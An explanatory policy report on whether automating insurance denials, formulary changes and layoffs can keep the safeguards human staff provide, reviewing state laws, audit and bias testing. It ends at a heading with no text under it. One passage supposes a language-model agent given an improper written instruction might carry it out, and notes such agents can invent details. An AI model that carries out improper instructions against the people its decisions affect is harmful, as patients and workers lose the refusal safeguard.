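# Automating insurance denials, drug formularies and layoffs: can the safeguards that human staff provide be kept?

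## The three decisions and what human staff do in them

Health insurers decline to pay for treatments, drug plans stop covering medicines, and employers dismiss workers to cut costs. Each of these is an adverse decision, meaning a decision against the person it affects. Nurses, doctors, pharmacists, managers and lawyers do much of the work behind such decisions, and software does a growing share of it, especially at insurers. An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation to help someone make one. It can be anything from a set of fixed rules to an AI model.

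The people who make these decisions provide four staff safeguards. They can notice when a general rule fits an individual case badly. They can refuse an improper instruction, or report it. They answer for the result to a court, a licensing board or their own superiors. And they can correct a mistake once somebody points it out. Staff don't always exercise these safeguards, and some employers make it hard to, but a person in the job is at least able to.

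### A request for nursing-home care

Take an 82-year-old woman in a Michigan hospital who has had surgery for a broken hip and can't yet manage at home. Her doctors want to send her to a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home for short-term care and rehabilitation. Who decides how long she stays depends on her insurance. Under traditional Medicare, the US government's health program for people over 65, the facility's own medical staff decide when she can safely leave, as the attorney Eric Krupa told Fortune (2022). Under Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers receive a set payment per member to provide the same benefits, her insurer decides.

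The plan also usually decides before she arrives whether it will pay, a step called prior authorization. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, 95 percent of Medicare Advantage members in 2026 belong to plans that require it for skilled nursing stays. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for such a stay in 2023, according to the same analysis, so a plan on a fixed budget has an obvious reason to scrutinize these requests.

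Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan's *Post-acute care services for Medicare Advantage members* (2025), a guide for hospitals and nursing homes, describes who does what for stays that begin on or after January 5, 2026. The hospital sends the request to WellSky, a contractor, with the patient's history, recent therapy notes and a statement of who could care for the patient at home. WellSky's clinical team compares the records with Medicare's rules and a set of clinical criteria called InterQual. If the request arrives by 4 p.m., WellSky decides or asks for more information the same day. WellSky denies the request if the records are illegible or lack enough detail to show the patient's condition.

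Before WellSky denies a request, it phones the hospital and offers a peer-to-peer review, a conversation with one of its medical directors. If nobody at the hospital can make the call in time, the denial goes out. Federal rules, reproduced by FindLaw, also require a physician or other health professional with suitable expertise and a current license to review the decision before a plan denies care as medically unnecessary. The patient then receives the reasons in writing and an explanation of how to appeal.

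WellSky approves only a certain number of days, checks her progress halfway through, and expects the nursing home to ask for more if she needs them. This is concurrent review, done during treatment; retrospective review is done afterward. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that both, like prior authorization, count as utilization review when the issue is whether care is medically necessary. Refusals during a stay can be harsher than others. KFF Health News' *Nursing Home Surprise* describes Paula Christopherson, aged 97, whose insurer told her to go home after 11 days in a Minnesota facility, although her medical team thought she was too unwell. The facility told her she could pay several thousand dollars, appeal or leave.

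If our patient appeals her original denial, the file goes to Blue Cross's own appeals unit, not back to WellSky. This is an internal appeal, and a fast one takes up to 72 hours. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) explains that if the internal appeal fails, the case goes automatically to external review by an independent reviewer under contract to Medicare, and that three more levels of appeal are available after that, the last before a federal judge. When a plan cuts short a stay, as in Christopherson's case, the appeal goes straight to an outside quality organization, according to Blue Cross's guide.

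Human staff judge the individual case during the review and again in the peer-to-peer call, where a doctor can explain that the daughter listed as a caregiver works nights. Reviewers are answerable partly because they can lose their licenses. Appeals allow wrong denials to be corrected. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the inspector general of the US health department, reports that 19 insurers denied 12 percent of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and their providers appealed 18 percent of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed denials. This overturn rate is not the share of all denials that were wrong, because people may well appeal their strongest cases.

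Refusal is harder to observe from outside because a reviewer who declines to follow an instruction seldom leaves a public trace. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations did find one instance in the records of Humana, a large insurer. Some of Humana's medical reviewers objected to suggesting hospice (care for the dying, which Medicare Advantage does not cover) as an alternative to a long-term hospital stay. Medical directors removed the suggestion from the company's response letters, but some training materials kept it. Staff refusal seems able to achieve about this much, changing what patients read while leaving part of the practice in place.

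### The removal of a drug from a plan's list

A formulary is the list of drugs that a health plan covers or a hospital uses, with any conditions attached. Suppose a plan with half a million members covers two brands of blood thinner. The maker of one offers a much larger discount if the plan drops the other, which four thousand members take.

The idea usually starts with an analyst at the plan or at the pharmacy benefit manager, a company that runs drug coverage on a plan's behalf. A clinical pharmacist then reads the trials and writes a review of whether the two drugs prevent strokes equally well, whether they cause bleeding at the same rate, and which patients can take only one of them. The review goes to the pharmacy and therapeutics committee, a group of physicians, pharmacists and others who judge the evidence. Some of these committees have legal duties. If the committee finds the drugs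 interchangeable for most patients, contracting staff settle the price, the plan updates its list, and the 4,000 members get a letter.

Some of them won't read it and will learn of the change at the pharmacy, where a computer rejects the claim in seconds. The doctor can then prescribe the drug the plan still covers or file an exception request, which asks the plan to cover the old one for this patient. A pharmacist or physician at the plan considers the request, and the patient can appeal a refusal.

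Judgement of the individual case plays little part in a formulary committee's vote because the committee is not considering a particular patient, though members do remember patients who did badly after a similar switch. Staff judge individual cases later, when they review exception requests. Refusal might involve a pharmacist who won't leave an unfavorable trial out of the review, or a committee member who reports a colleague's payments from a manufacturer. Members are accountable for their vote because they are named professionals and the minutes are kept on file, though the contracting staff who wanted the discount are less exposed. The committee can correct a mistake by restoring the drug, and the plan can correct it for individual patients by granting exceptions.

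### The choice of 400 people to lay off

A layoff is a dismissal to reduce the workforce, not for anything the worker did. If a manufacturer with 5,000 employees loses its largest customer, the board might set a savings target, which finance staff convert into a number of jobs to cut, say 400. Human resources decides which departments will shrink and draws up criteria, perhaps skills, past performance ratings and length of service. Managers score their staff, and human resources merges the scores into a ranked list. Employment lawyers check whether the list includes a disproportionate share of older workers, women or members of a racial group, and executives approve it. Managers then tell the workers and offer them severance pay, often on the condition that they give up the right to sue.

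A manager who knows that an employee's poor rating covers the months of her cancer treatment can say so before the layoff list is final. A human resources officer can refuse to quietly add the name of someone who recently complained about safety. If the case reaches court, the people who scored employees and approved the list can be made to testify about their reasons, and most of them know this while scoring. The weak point is correction, which takes almost no effort while the list is a draft but becomes very difficult once 400 people have left.

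AI can cause a layoff by replacing work, or it can be used to choose who is laid off. When a bank installs a chatbot and closes its call center, AI has caused the layoff, even if a human manager picked every name. If our manufacturer feeds its personnel files into a ranking model, AI chooses the people, though it hasn't taken over anyone's work. Both can happen in the same layoff. The safeguards that staff provide apply mainly to choosing people, since careful study of an employee's file does little for her if the whole department is closing.

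### Why the differences matter

A claim denial concerns one person, and an insurer can reverse it without changing anyone else's claim. This makes it reasonable, up to a point, to rely on correcting mistakes afterward. But a reversal that restores the money can't make up for three weeks of missed therapy or undo a fall at home in the meantime.

A formulary decision applies to thousands of patients. If 5 percent of the 4,000 patients do poorly on the replacement drug, each of those 200 people needs a doctor to notice the problem and request an exception. Granting an exception to one patient doesn't change the rule for the next. An error in the evidence review therefore does far more damage than an error in any single exception, and should be caught before the vote.

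A layoff ranks people against each other. If one name comes off a list of 400 and the savings target stays the same, the person ranked 401st is added. A worker can't show from her own file alone that the ranking treated her unfairly. She also needs her colleagues' scores, which she normally won't have. Even an employer who admits the error may have no job to give back, since others have taken over her work and she may have moved away or signed her severance agreement. A safeguard that operates only after the decision is therefore much less useful for layoffs than for insurance claims, where it might work tolerably well.

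### How far the software goes

"AI made the decision" can describe very different arrangements. Software may sort files and leave everything else to staff. It may recommend an outcome that takes effect only if a person approves it. It may make decisions that stand unless a person objects, or it may decide alone.

One product can work at two of these degrees at once. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained minutes describing a model at UnitedHealthcare, the country's largest Medicare Advantage insurer, that divided requests into those the company could "auto approve" and those it set aside for its review team. The software would decide the first group alone and only sort the second. It had no power to deny requests, but the minutes recorded that people denied more of them during early testing. The company attributed the increase to reviewers finding contrary evidence that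 the original review had missed. That explanation may be right, and it would count in the model's favor.

Of the degrees of automation, recommendation is the one where practice can differ most from the formal description, because a reviewer who always follows the recommendation has in effect let the algorithm decide. naviHealth, a contractor that UnitedHealthcare's parent company bought in 2020, used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need care, based on the records of similar patients. For one patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019, it projected 16.6 days. According to the patient's attorney, naviHealth ended coverage on day 17. One case can't establish that the projection caused the denial, and UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the algorithm did not make decisions about admission to such facilities.

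The difference between recommending and deciding unless someone objects is what happens when a busy person does nothing. Suppose software proposes 400 names for layoffs. If managers must put each name forward before it goes on the list, a worker whose manager does nothing keeps her job. If managers instead have three days to object before the notices go out, she loses it, even though the software and the managers are the same.

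Full automation is already ordinary. The pharmacy computer rejects the blood thinner without anyone reviewing the decision, and nobody regards it as AI. This is tolerable because people wrote the rule beforehand and hear requests for exceptions afterwards. Automation is worrying when those people are missing or have the role only on paper. KFF describes a US Department of Labor case against a large claims administrator that allegedly denied claims automatically and in bulk, without assessing medical necessity for each patient. The case ended in a settlement with a fund for those affected, and the allegations didn't necessarily involve AI.

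The degree of automation is therefore separate from the kind of software. Fixed rules apply conditions that somebody wrote down, such as "reject any drug not on the list", so an outsider can in principle read them and find the bad one. A predictive model learns from past cases to estimate, for example, the probability that a reviewer would approve a request or the expected length of a stay. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that such models reveal little about why they produced a particular result, and that a model trained on an insurer's past denials can learn old mistakes as correct answers.

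Language-model agents are the newest kind. A language model produces text in response to text, and an agent uses one to carry out a series of steps, such as reading a hospital record, requesting a missing therapy note, comparing the record with the coverage criteria and drafting the letter. An agent can take in details that no form has a box for, which makes it more like a human reviewer than a scoring model is, but it can also invent details. An agent given an improper written instruction might decline it or carry it out, whereas a fixed rule cannot refuse to apply, so whether software can provide the refusal safeguard becomes a practical question.

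### The question and three answers

The question is whether an organization that automates part or all of an adverse decision can keep the four safeguards at least as strong as its staff provide them now, and what arrangements that would take. The fair comparison is with reviewers and managers as they actually work, with their quotas and their employers' interest in the outcome. Insurers' staff worked under a financial incentive to deny care long before they were offered language models. The subcommittee found that CVS, another large insurer, credited denials of inpatient stays with saving more than $660 million in 2018 on its Medicare Advantage members alone.

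Three positions dominate the argument. The first is that a person must make every adverse decision, whatever software does beforehand. The second is that organizations may automate these decisions where testing shows that the safeguards remain, and should keep people making them where it doesn't. The third is that new rules specific to AI are unnecessary because existing law already makes insurers, plans and employers responsible for their decisions, whatever tools they use.

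The positions overlap. Mello and colleagues see benefit in automating approval of clearly allowable requests, since insurers approve most requests already, which places them near the second view. For likely denials, they want a medical professional to assess the request before any AI tool has summarized the file and recommended refusal. This is stricter than many versions of the first view, which require a human decision but don't specify what the person can read before making it.

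## The case for requiring a person to make every adverse decision

Doctors' associations and state legislators are the main advocates of this position, and they argue for it mostly in health insurance. It has support in both US parties. Tina Orwall, a Democrat, sponsored Washington State's law, which passed both chambers with no votes against it. Julie Willoughby, a Republican, sponsored Arizona's, and Fox News reported her view that under the law "a doctor, not a computer, is making medical decisions".

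In Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026), Orwall argues that only physicians should have the power to deny care, because "they've taken an oath to do no harm", and an AI system can't take one. The same release cites a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organization, in which more than 60 percent of physicians were concerned that insurers' use of AI would increase denials. Because the survey measures concern among physicians, who lose time and money to denials, it can't show that AI has caused more of them.

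Requiring a person to make every adverse decision still allows a great deal of automation. Orwall's law lets software approve requests and requires a person only for refusals. This makes sense if a mistaken approval only costs the insurer money, while a mistaken denial can leave a patient without treatment. An insurer that refuses 12 percent of requests, the rate the inspector general found for nursing-facility admissions, could still let software approve the other 88 percent.

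### Why a person, and why a licensed one

A reviewer has to decide whether a particular patient needs a treatment, and the answer can depend on one line in the patient's record. Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote California's SB 1120, gave that as his reason for the law. "An algorithm cannot fully understand a patient's unique medical history or needs," he said in The Almanac's *Becker bill targets use of AI in denying health claims* (2024). A model that predicts recovery times from similar patients may be right on average but badly wrong about someone whose wound became infected, unless its inputs include the infection.

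The individual nature of medical necessity is a good argument against a model that never receives the patient's record. It is a weaker argument against a language-model agent that can process the whole record. Legislators in California and Washington have in effect conceded this by requiring insurers' software to base its output on the patient's own history and circumstances, which would be pointless if software couldn't take them into account. The argument therefore supports a rule about what information goes into a decision, but it isn't enough to show that a person must make the decision.

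Orwall tries to supply the rest by pointing to the oath. The Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims* similarly appeals to the "training, experience, and ethical responsibility" of licensed professionals. A doctor who denies care carelessly has breached her own duty and may have to explain herself to a licensing board. An insurer may pay for a bad model's mistakes, but the model has no license that a board could revoke.

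However, the doctor who decides on a denial works for the insurer. Bindu Nayak of the Washington State Medical Association praised Orwall's bill for keeping patient care in physicians' hands, but the insurer's physician can still refuse a treatment that the patient's physician requested. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) is more careful, opening with a finding that insurers decide what to cover and have no responsibility for diagnosis or treatment plans. Doctors swear their oath as people who treat patients, and it is debatable how far that oath binds a doctor who reviews requests for payment.

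A named person can also answer questions. AGORA's copy of *California SB 1120* (2024) requires an insurer that refuses care to give the patient's doctor the name and direct phone number or extension of the professional responsible. The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* (2026) will entitle the doctor to talk to a reviewer within seven business days of hearing about a denial. The Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 197* (2025) requires insurers' reviewers to try to discuss the case with the doctor before refusing care.

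A language model could also hold such a conversation, and an insurer could authorize it to reverse the decision during the call. But a court can't put a model under oath, and nobody can discipline it for a past answer. The case for requiring a person therefore rests mostly on accountability, and it is only as strong as the means of finding out who made the decision and how.

### How the laws word the requirement

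The federal rule came before the state laws. CMS (2023), the agency that runs Medicare, requires Medicare Advantage plans to decide medical necessity based on each patient's circumstances. In February 2024 the agency sent plans a memo on algorithms. A plan may use one to assist its staff, but AAMC's *CMS Addresses Use AI Medicare Advantage Plans* explains that an algorithm breaks the rule if it determines coverage from "a larger data set" instead of the patient's history, her physician's recommendations or her clinical notes. National Law Review's *CMS Issues Guidance on Usage of AI in Making Coverage Determinations* (2024) reports that the plan must make sure its software complies. A health professional must review each denial, but she isn't required to form her own view before she sees the software's output.

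Several states have since gone further. California's act took effect on January 1, 2025, according to Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. Washington's followed on June 11, 2026, and the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) on July 1, 2026. Iowa's starts in two stages. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) gives July 1, 2026, for the whole act, but the enrolled text applies the qualified-reviewer requirements only to requests made from January 1, 2027. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026) and the Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (SB 319, 2026) also take effect on January 1, 2027.

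| Law | Who decides a medical-necessity denial | What that person must do | What outsiders receive or may inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rule | A physician or other professional with suitable expertise reviews it | Apply the patient's own circumstances | Written reasons |
| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician or competent licensed professional | Consider the doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and her circumstances | A name and phone number for the doctor; regulators may inspect the software |
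| Washington SB 5395 | A licensed physician or licensed health professional | Same as California | Credentials in the denial notice; audits of AI policies; yearly figures on denials involving AI |
| Arizona HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director | Review the denial individually, using independent medical judgement | Nothing new |
| Utah SB 319 | Someone who knows the condition, or consults a specialist who does | Use independent medical judgement, with one exception; not rely solely on another source | Notice of AI use for the regulator, providers and members |
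| Georgia SB 444 | A human reviewer, with a clinical peer taking part | Nothing further, but software may not supersede the peer's judgement | Nothing on AI |
| Iowa HF 2635, now | No one in particular | Not use AI as the sole basis | Nothing on AI |
| Iowa HF 2635, from 2027 | For a physician's request, a physician in the same or a similar specialty | Sign the reasons; discuss them on request | A statement of the reviewer's training |

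Iowa now has a sole-basis rule, meaning that an automated output may not be the only ground for an adverse decision. The rule covers denying, delaying or downgrading a request, and downgrading includes moving an urgent request into the ordinary queue. But the act doesn't define "sole basis", and the phrase has two natural readings. It could mean that no person takes part, in which case one click by an employee satisfies the rule. An insurer would naturally prefer this reading. It could also mean that the employee adds no reason of her own.

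An earlier text of the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* barred software from being "the sole basis" of a denial. The act as passed instead forbids software to issue a denial before a human review in which a clinical peer "participates". This requires a qualified person to take part, which a sole-basis rule alone doesn't, but it doesn't require her to make the decision. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes the law as requiring a licensed provider's approval. The law may work that way when the peer disagrees with the software, because it bars the software from superseding her judgement, but that protection doesn't apply if she hasn't formed one.

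Arizona and Utah require the person making the decision to exercise independent medical judgement and forbid her to rely solely on recommendations from any other source. Arizona's act doesn't mention AI. It applies equally to a model's output, a nurse's note and a contractor's worksheet, so an insurer can't avoid the rule by arguing that its software isn't AI. Utah's act leaves a gap, because a reviewer who doesn't know the condition is exempt from the independent-judgement requirement if she consults a specialist, though the ban on sole reliance still applies. The same provision mentions a license only for appeals, not for the initial decision.

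A reviewer who reads the software's summary, finds it plausible and signs has arguably complied with a sole-basis rule but arguably broken an independent-judgement rule. This is the main practical difference between the two rules. But compliance with an independent-judgement rule depends on what the reviewer was thinking, which is hard to prove.

California and Washington reduce the difficulty by listing what the reviewer must consider, because a computer system can log who opened a record and for how long. Washington's act also keeps the weaker rule that AI may not be the "sole means" of denying care. California's law has no such qualifier: software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. The ban covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", which includes fixed rules as well as AI models. Software still seems to be allowed to make a recommendation to the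 reviewer. For such cases, the Alabama Legislature's *SB63*, in force since October 1, 2026, usefully adds that the person who decides must be competent to evaluate the AI's recommendation in light of the patient's particular circumstances.

Disclosure is of limited use to patients. Washington's denial notices must give the credentials and specialty of whoever had "clinical oversight" of the determination, who may not be the person who read the file. Utah's insurers will have to tell members that they use AI to review requests, but members will learn nothing from this about their own requests. Regulators can make more use of the figures that insurers must report. Washington's insurers must report what percentage of their denials involved AI. Maryland's must report their adverse decisions every quarter and whether they used software to make them, according to Silverboard and colleagues, and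 the state's insurance commissioner may investigate a significant increase.

### One denial under a weak rule and a strong one

Suppose a baker has shoulder surgery, and her surgeon requests 12 more sessions of physical therapy. The insurer's model compares her with other patients who had the same operation, most of whom finished therapy within 20 sessions, and recommends denying the request. Page 31 of her record mentions a nerve injury that has slowed her recovery, but the software's summary leaves it out. A nurse at the insurer reads the summary and clicks "deny".

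If the only rule is that AI may not be the sole basis for a denial, the insurer can't let the software send the letter by itself. But the rule probably doesn't stop the denial the baker received, because the insurer can point to the nurse who made it. The baker's lawyer could argue that the nurse contributed nothing, and might win, but the lawyer would first have to find out what the nurse had read.

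Washington's rule might still let the nurse decide, since the act accepts any licensed health professional working within her scope of practice. But she has to consider the surgeon's recommendation and the baker's history and individual circumstances, and it would be hard to claim that she did so from one paragraph. If she reads the record as far as page 31, she'll probably approve the sessions or phone the surgeon. The AI's recommendation is also suspect, because Washington doesn't allow insurers to use AI that bases its determination solely on group data. The rule can't stop a nurse from reading about the nerve injury and deciding that 20 sessions are enough anyway. That may be a bad decision, but the nurse would have made it herself, and the baker would have to appeal.

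From January, Iowa will require a physician in the surgeon's specialty, or a similar one, to make this decision and sign the reasons. Such a physician is more likely than a nurse to ask about nerve damage. But the act's explicit requirement that the reviewer consider the medical records applies only to appeals, and the surgeon gains the right to a conversation only after the denial.

### What most of the laws leave out

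Suppose the baker's policy covers 20 sessions a year and the software rejects the twenty-first. The insurer has applied a term of the contract without judging whether she needs the therapy, and most of these laws don't require anyone to look at the claim. KFF points out that almost all of the state laws deal with utilization review and don't necessarily apply to administrative decisions like this one. If the software has counted two canceled appointments as sessions, this denial is as wrong as the other one.

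The omission has a reason, since a clerk can count appointments without a medical degree. But laws that require a doctor to decide medical questions generally don't require a clerk to decide the rest, which gives insurers a motive to classify refusals as administrative. When a request arrives without a therapy note, an insurer might refuse it for missing paperwork or because the record fails to show medical necessity. If the insurer cites missing paperwork, a clinician may never see the request.

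The acts also cover different stages of a claim. The AI provisions in Iowa, Utah and Washington concern prior authorization, whereas California's also cover reviews during and after treatment. Arizona's act covers claims as well as prior authorization but mentions only denials, not delays. Some insurers also downcode claims, paying for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. Since July 2026, Indiana has barred insurers from downcoding on AI's output alone, without a professional's review of the medical record, according to Silverboard and colleagues. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require a person to make or review every downcoding decision, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026).

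The state laws leave out many patients. Washington's legislators wrote that they intend to extend the new protections to managed care for low-income residents "as soon as feasible", and federal law prevents states from regulating most employer health plans. None of these acts covers layoffs, though California legislators considered a similar limit on automated dismissals in SB 947.

Congress might also override some of these state laws. KFF reports that the Trump administration wants federal legislation to preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws but leave general consumer protections in place. If that happened, Arizona's act could be easier to defend than the others because it regulates medical directors and doesn't mention AI.

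### Whether a signature means anything

Even if these arguments are right, a human decision may be worth little if the person barely looks at the case. According to Washington Senate Democrats, doctors at the insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 through an algorithm-based process, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Some claims may have taken longer than others, but nobody can read 300,000 medical records in 100 hours. Licensed doctors who had sworn oaths denied those claims, so a law that only required a doctor's decision would have changed nothing. It could even make matters worse by letting an insurer present a computer's output as a doctor's judgement and leave the blame with an employee who had no time to do better.

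Supporters of these laws cite the Cigna figures as a reason to require independent review and not just a signature. In Arizona, a medical director already had to sign and explain every prior authorization denial based on medical necessity, according to a legislative summary, the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2175*. The new act added requirements for individual review and independent judgement, and extended both to claims. A bill in the Louisiana Legislature would require the signature to come from a physician "who personally reviewed the medical record".

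This answers the objection in extreme cases. Under California's or Washington's wording, a review of 1.2 seconds would be strong evidence of a violation, because no one can consider a medical history in that time. A five-minute review would be much weaker evidence. The reviewer might also have automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and a statute's wording can't guarantee that reviewers catch errors.

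Legislators could do more than they have. In these provisions, none of the six states sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload. None requires reviewers to assess a request before seeing the software's recommendation, a step Mello and colleagues propose, and none protects reviewers who approve more care than their employer would like.

The argument from professional duty depends on the doctor having something to lose. The version of HB 2175 before the Arizona Legislature in February 2025 banned AI denials outright and made it unprofessional conduct for a health professional to deny a claim without individual review, which would have put her license at risk. The enacted text contains neither provision. Iowa's act targets the organization, whose authority to conduct utilization review the insurance commissioner may suspend for a pattern of violations. Pressure on the company may well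 be more effective, since the company sets the quotas, but a state that penalizes only the insurer has given up part of its reason for requiring a doctor.

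## The case for automating with tested safeguards

If a licensed doctor can deny a claim in 1.2 seconds, requiring a doctor doesn't guarantee that anyone has judged the case. Some researchers conclude that insurers and regulators should test whether each safeguard works, whether a person or software provides it. On this view, AI may take over much of the work if the organization rebuilds the safeguards around the software and keeps measuring how well they work. People should keep doing the job where tests show that the software falls short.

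The fullest statement of the position is *The AI Arms Race in Health Insurance Utilization Review*, which Michelle Mello and three Stanford colleagues published in the journal Health Affairs in January 2026. In a February policy brief, Mello and colleagues accept that AI may be unsuitable for the more complex reviews until it improves. They would also keep people in charge of denials. They therefore disagree with the doctors' associations more about how much else software should do, and how to tell whether it works, than about who signs a denial.

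### What software might do better

Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93 percent of prior authorization requests between 2019 and 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*. For many of the patients whose requests were approved, the review added little except a wait. Software can extract the basic facts from a medical record and compare them with the coverage rules, which would leave reviewers more time for difficult cases.

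AI could also help with the paperwork. Insurers don't have direct access to medical records, so they rely on summaries, often prepared by office staff without clinical training. If the hospital leaves a therapy note out of our hip patient's request, a completeness check could catch the omission before the insurer refuses. After a refusal, AI can estimate whether an appeal would succeed and draft the letter. The Stanford team expects easier appeals to discourage bad denials as well as correct them, presumably because an insurer gains little from a denial it soon has to reverse.

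Little data supports these expectations so far. Mello and colleagues concede that evidence on how well the tools work is scarce, and Mello complains that insurers "haven't shared the information that would validate their claims". Her team's first-hand evidence comes from assessing tools at Stanford's hospitals, which ask insurers for payment but don't decide whether it is approved.

### What insurers use AI for

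The best figures come from a 2024 survey of 93 large health insurers in 16 states by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate their work. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), which invites companies to join a Medicare pilot, cites two more figures from what it calls a 2025 survey, also of insurers in 16 states. This may be the same survey, since the RFA's source is materials for a later NAIC meeting.

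| What the insurers reported | Share | Survey year given |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for some operational purpose | 84% | 2024 |
| Using AI for utilization management, broadly defined | 56% | 2024 |
| Using AI to decide or process claims | 44% | 2024 |
| Using AI for prior authorization | 37% | 2024 |
| Using AI, planning to use it or planning to explore it | 92% | 2025 |
| Working with outside companies to add AI | 83% | 2025 |

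The 84 percent figure covers insurers' use of AI for many tasks besides denying care, including programs for managing chronic diseases. Even the 37 percent figure combines insurers whose software only approves requests with those whose software recommends refusals. Because the survey counts companies, it can't show how many patients' requests involve the software. Adoption has probably grown since 2024.

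The survey's findings on supervision were less favorable. Mello and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors and hospitals when they have used AI. Many don't document how accurate their models are or test them for bias. One large insurer had adopted 1,000 AI tools, and the researchers consider meaningful oversight of that many unrealistic.

Some failures come from missing information. A tool that estimates when a patient can leave rehabilitation rarely has data about who can help her at home, so it wouldn't know that our patient's daughter works nights. Other failures come from claims workers, who often lack clinical training, work under extreme time pressure and may not recognize an invented detail in an AI summary. If the software also learns from which outputs the staff accept, any error they miss becomes a training example.

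A tool that predicts whether appeals will succeed can have a similar effect. If an insurer has spent years upholding wrongful denials of a certain back treatment, a model trained on those decisions will predict that appeals over the treatment will fail. That prediction gives the insurer a reason to keep denying the treatment.

### How the proposed safeguards would work

Under automatic approval with human review of denials, software compares each request with the coverage rules and approves it if it meets every condition. All other requests go to a clinician, who may approve them, ask for more information or refuse. Since the software cannot refuse requests, its mistakes should only cost the insurer money or delay the patient's treatment, not prevent it. This approach could save a lot of time. CMS cites a pilot at Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts in which an automated tool could process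 88 percent of requests for hip and knee procedures in real time, though the figure is the company's own.

Mello and colleagues want insurers to attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals and keep its summaries out of harder cases. The same design would do little for workers facing a layoff. If the savings target were fixed, each worker the software cleared to stay would increase the risk to the rest.

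Testing the software's accuracy requires past requests with known correct answers. If testers treat the insurer's past decisions as correct, the software can score well by repeating the insurer's mistakes. It is better to have independent clinicians decide the same requests from the full records, without knowing what the insurer decided.

The tester also has to choose the right measure. Suppose 9,300 of 10,000 requests deserve approval. Software that approved everything would be 93 percent accurate without detecting any unjustified requests. At 95 percent accuracy, software could still hold up 500 requests that deserved approval. The useful figure for patients is the share of deserving requests that the software fails to approve, and an insurer can report high overall accuracy without revealing it.

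A bias test calculates that share separately for different groups, such as by race, language or region. Bair (2026), in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, explains why results might differ between groups even when the coverage rules are neutral. Billing records reflect which patients had a specialist nearby and which clinics knew how to word a request. A model that uses past payment as a sign of medical need can therefore rate patients with poor access to care as healthier than they are. Insurers would have to repeat both tests whenever the model or the coverage policy changed.

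An audit examines decisions that the organization has already made. It is most informative when the auditor picks the decisions at random, since appealed denials may not be typical. Suppose an insurer has issued 20,000 denials. An auditor picks 400 at random and has independent clinicians decide them again, and they find that 40 were wrong. The estimated error rate is 10 percent, give or take about three percentage points, which implies between 1,400 and 2,600 wrongful denials. The estimate comes too late for many of those patients, but it gives a regulator grounds to make the insurer reopen the denials that the auditor did not review.

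The auditor and the patient both need a record of what the software received and produced. In the baker's case, a log would show that her file contained the note about nerve damage, that the summary omitted it, and that the nurse opened only the summary. Bair proposes a "denial trace" for patients. Each refusal would list the coverage rule, the part of it that the request didn't meet, any missing documents and what would count as adequate evidence. It would also show whether the problem was missing paperwork or a judgement about medical need, and a clinician would attest to having reviewed it. The patient's doctor could then answer the specific objection, and a regulator could count how often each objection led to a refusal. But the stated reasons may leave out the software's influence on the reviewer, so Bair separately wants vendors to disclose whether they use AI to extract documents,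 sort requests or recommend outcomes.

Publishing overturn rates is the easiest of these measures, since insurers already know how many of their denials they reverse. A high rate should embarrass an insurer and attract a regulator's attention, but a low rate is ambiguous because, as Bair points out, it can be hard to appeal. An insurer could also lower its rate by rejecting more appeals, unless independent reviewers decide them. Mello and colleagues want regulators to make insurers report more than basic rates, including which tools they used, how they applied them and what the results were.

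On paper, these measures together cover judgement of individual cases, accountability and correction of errors reasonably well. None of them replaces the employee who refuses an improper instruction, though an audit might detect the effects months later if the auditor is independent of whoever gave the instruction.

### What regulators and insurers have promised

The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023. It is a template that doesn't bind insurers until their state's regulator issues it. Regulators who issue it expect each insurer to have a written program for governing its AI systems, including how it tests them, monitors them and supervises outside vendors. They can ask for the records during an investigation. The bulletin leaves the choice of tests largely to the insurer and sets no maximum error rate. The NAIC's survey came the following year, so a lack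 of guidance can't fully explain the weak documentation it found.

In June 2025, insurers jointly pledged through their trade association, AHIP, that medical professionals would continue to review every refusal made on clinical grounds, which they described as a standard already in place. They also aimed to answer at least 80 percent of electronic requests for approval in real time in 2027, as long as the paperwork was complete. In outline, this is automatic approval with human review of denials. But the pledge is voluntary, doesn't specify how long reviewers must spend or what they must read, and doesn't cover refusals on administrative grounds. Mello and colleagues welcome a further promise to explain denials more clearly.

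### Medicare's trial in six states

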